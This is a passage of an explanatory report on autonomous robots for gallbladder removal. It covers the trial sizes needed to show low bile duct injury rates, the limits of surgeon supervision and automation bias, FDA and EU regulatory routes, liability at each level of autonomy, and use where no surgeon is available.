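Ruling out a rare injury takes far more cases. If the true injury rate is $q$, the chance of $n$ operations without an injury is $(1-q)^n$. To rule out a rate above 0.3% with 95% confidence, this chance has to be at most 5% when $q = 0.003$:

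$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.003)} \approx 1{,}000$$

(This is a one-sided test. The stricter two-sided convention used for the eight gallbladders would require about 1,230.)

Even a robot that meets the limit could easily fail this test by bad luck. If its true injury rate were 0.1%, a third of the limit, it would have only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 operations without an injury. A sensible trial would be larger and allow for one or two injuries.

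| Rate to rule out | No injuries | One injury | Two injuries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3% | 1,000 operations | 1,600 | 2,100 |
| 0.12% | 2,500 | 4,000 | 5,200 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |

A randomised trial comparing the robot directly with surgeons would have to be even larger. It would need about 7,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the injury rate from 0.3% to 0.6%.

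These numbers apply only to consecutive patients, including the difficult ones. Burns and colleagues found that an acutely inflamed gallbladder raised the odds of injury by 74%. One study in their review found that unusual bile ducts raised the odds about sixteenfold, though that estimate is based on roughly eight injuries. The Johns Hopkins team left out gallbladders with awkward anatomy, and a thousand successes on such a selection would show very little about the patients most likely to be injured.

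A company couldn't prove that its robot has a low injury rate by showing that it obtains a good critical view of safety, even though that outcome is more common than injury. Burns and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the view and fewer injuries. The view may still reduce injuries, since the studies had too few of them to detect a benefit and surgeons documented the view badly. In one study, only 12.4% of operation notes described it correctly.

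Developers could test an autonomous policy's choices before letting it control a robot. The software would process video of surgeons operating and mark the tubes it would clip, and experts would check the marks. Developers could use thousands of recorded operations for this, at no risk to patients. The recordings wouldn't show whether the robot could place the clip, or how it would handle the view after its own dissection.

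### What a supervising surgeon can stop

Suppose a surgeon is watching an autonomous instrument that moves at 50 millimetres per second, and takes half a second to react when it goes the wrong way. It travels

$$50 \times 0.5 = 25 \text{ mm}$$

before the surgeon does anything, which is more than enough to reach the common bile duct from the cystic duct. If the stop command took as long to arrive as the humanoid's movement commands did (156 milliseconds), the instrument would go another 8 millimetres. To keep the total under 2 millimetres, the robot would have to move at about 3 millimetres per second.

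Half a second is also probably too short for someone who has just spent a hundred uneventful operations supervising. Heather Agler, a deputy director of the FDA office responsible for surgical devices, warns in *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (2026) that a machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt, that users who do less may lose track of what is happening, and that clinicians may defer to a machine even when it is wrong (automation bias).

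Supervision is more useful when the robot has to stop for the surgeon's approval before it clips or cuts. The surgeon then has time to think, but still has to catch nearly every error. If the policy chose the wrong tube in 5% of patients, the surgeon would have to catch 94% of those mistakes to reduce the injury rate to 0.3%. With a better policy, mistakes would be so rare that the surgeon might stop looking carefully. One remedy would be for the surgeon to identify the duct and artery before the software displays its choice.

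### Automatic limits, unfamiliar anatomy and handover

Software can stop a bad movement much faster than a person can. The force monitor that Jia and colleagues built for their supply-fetching humanoid responded in 20 milliseconds. An instrument moving at 50 millimetres per second travels only 1 millimetre in that time, plus its braking distance. Engineers can also limit speed and pulling force, or keep the instrument out of a zone around the common bile duct.

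A forbidden zone works only if the software has the right positions for both the duct and the instrument. The tip of the humanoid's instrument could be a centimetre from where the software calculated, and a margin wide enough to allow for that error would close off much of the hepatocystic triangle. None of these limits would prevent a clip from going on the wrong duct if the movement was slow, gentle and accurate.

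The policy would need some way to detect that a case is unlike its training and call for help. Engineers can measure how far an image is from the training images, or train several policies and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Suppose the policy would choose the wrong duct in 5% of patients, and the detector flagged 90% of those cases. The error would still go unflagged in 0.5% of all patients. If the detector also flagged 10% of the ordinary cases, 14% of operations would set off an alarm, and about two-thirds of the alarms would be false. The worst errors may also be the hardest to flag, because surgeons clip the common bile duct by mistake when it looks like an ordinary cystic duct.

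When the alarm sounds, a surgeon has to take over from the robot. In San Diego the robot held its instruments still during pauses, which is safe when nothing is bleeding. But if an artery has just torn, the surgeon needs control within seconds, with the hand controllers lined up with the instruments, and needs to know what the robot was doing. The aborted rabbit operation in Seoul showed that a handover can fail even when everyone expects it. Animal trials should therefore include takeovers at moments the surgeon doesn't choose, and record how long each takes and how much blood the animal loses.

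### How the FDA treats the two cases

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk and puts surgical robots in Class II, moderate risk (MedDeviceGuide, *Robotic Surgery Devices*). Their makers usually apply through a procedure called 510(k), in which they show that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Two teleoperated robots, Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus, received clearance in late 2025 (MedTech Dive, 2025). Instruments go through the same procedure. In March, the FDA cleared remanufactured robotic hooks and spatulas that cut with heat (FDA, 2026).

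The maker of a surgical humanoid could argue that it does the same job as a da Vinci. The FDA might reply that legs, and a pivot that exists only in software, raise new safety questions. The maker could then try the De Novo procedure, which is for moderate-risk devices with no predecessor. The ArtiSential instruments already have clearance, but they were designed for a surgeon's hand, so either their maker or the robot's maker would probably have to justify the new use.

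Adding autonomy to a Class II device can change its class. Agler told developers in August 2026 that it may mean going through premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding procedure, in which a company has to prove safety and effectiveness directly. The outcome depends on what the software does. One of Agler's examples, Moon Surgical's Maestro, recognises instruments in the picture and moves the camera to follow them, and it has a 510(k) number. A policy that cut the cystic duct would carry far more risk and would probably need premarket approval, though nobody has yet taken such a policy through the process.

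Retraining a policy on new data could change its behaviour, so a thousand safe operations by one version may not predict how the next will perform. SAGES (2025) points out that regulators designed the device classes for products whose function stays fixed. The FDA now lets companies describe certain software changes in advance and have them authorised along with the product, but this suits small, testable updates better than a new policy for dissection.

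### The European rules

In the European Union, a surgical robot has to meet the Medical Device Regulation, whether a surgeon or software chooses its movements. The AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" AI. After a dispute, EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 not to exempt medical devices from those duties, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains. An autonomous surgical policy would therefore have to satisfy both laws.

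The AI Act's duties for such products start on 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas, a year later than the original Act provided. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, had asked for the delay. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, also gives 2028 as the year the law takes full effect. The duties include designing the system so that a person can oversee it, stop it and stay alert to automation bias.

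The AI Act covers AI that serves as a safety component of a medical device. The San Diego instrument software contains no trained network, but a neural network that kept the teleoperated humanoid upright beside a patient could well count as a safety component.

### Who answers for an error

Even after regulators allow a company to sell a product, courts decide who pays if it injures someone. Courts have had almost no cases of autonomous surgery to rule on, so the table shows where responsibility would probably fall under ordinary negligence and product liability law.

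| Level | Example of an error | Who would probably answer | What is unsettled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0–1 | The surgeon clips the wrong duct through the robot | The surgeon and the hospital | Who is at fault if delay or a calibration error contributed |
| 2 | The surgeon marks the right spot and the robot misses it | The manufacturer, and perhaps the surgeon | How quickly a supervisor has to react |
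| 3 | The surgeon approves a bad plan | The surgeon and the manufacturer | Whether approval counts if the surgeon couldn't check the plan properly |
| 4 | The robot chooses the wrong duct under supervision | The manufacturer, the hospital and perhaps the supervisor | What a competent supervisor should have noticed |
| 5 | The robot chooses the wrong duct with nobody watching | The manufacturer and the hospital | Nearly everything |

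Responsibility is hardest to assign at levels 3 and 4. A company could blame every injury on the surgeon who pressed "approve", even if the surgeon had no realistic chance of catching the mistake. A fairer rule would hold supervising surgeons responsible only for errors that competent surgeons catch in tests of the same system.

In the United States, the approval procedure also affects how easily an injured patient can sue the manufacturer. The Supreme Court ruled in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval shields a manufacturer from many state-law claims, while 510(k) clearance gives much less protection. A patient hurt by an autonomous robot could therefore find it harder to sue its maker than a patient hurt by a teleoperated one. A new EU directive treats software as a product and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. It lets injured people claim for a defect without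 proving the company was careless, but it doesn't specify how much blame belongs to a supervisor.

### When there is no surgeon

Some people would accept autonomy sooner where patients can't get a surgeon. Nelson and colleagues cite a projected American shortage of 13,000 to 86,000 surgeons by 2036. Those figures look like a mistake, because they almost match the Association of American Medical Colleges' 2024 projection for doctors of all kinds, which put the shortage of surgeons at roughly 10,000 to 20,000. That is still a serious shortage, and many poorer countries are much worse off. Agler mentions that autonomous devices and remote surgery could help in remote areas and on military bases.

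The argument is strongest as a comparison of risks. If a patient has a 10% chance of dying without an operation, a robot that seriously harms 5% of its patients may be the better choice. Ruling out a 5% rate of serious harm takes 59 consecutive operations without serious harm, compared with 1,000 for the 0.3% limit.

However, a place without a surgeon also has nobody to supervise the robot, take over when it stops or open the abdomen when an artery tears. The autonomous robots tested so far have depended on people for those tasks, and often for the dissection. A policy would have to be more capable there than in a teaching hospital. The injuries it caused would also be harder to count, because a bile leak can take days to appear and the patient may live far from any clinic that would record it.

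Without a robot, doctors can often still treat an inflamed gallbladder with antibiotics or drain it through the skin, which may give them time to move the patient. The argument that a robot is better than no treatment is stronger for emergencies such as internal bleeding, where waiting is fatal, but no published control policy can handle those.

Teleoperation could help sooner than autonomy where patients are far from a surgeon. A surgeon in a city could operate through a robot in a rural hospital, provided the connection is reliable and someone at the bedside can finish the operation if it fails. Each operation would still occupy a surgeon. Autonomy could change that by letting one surgeon supervise several robots, but two robots might need help at the same moment.
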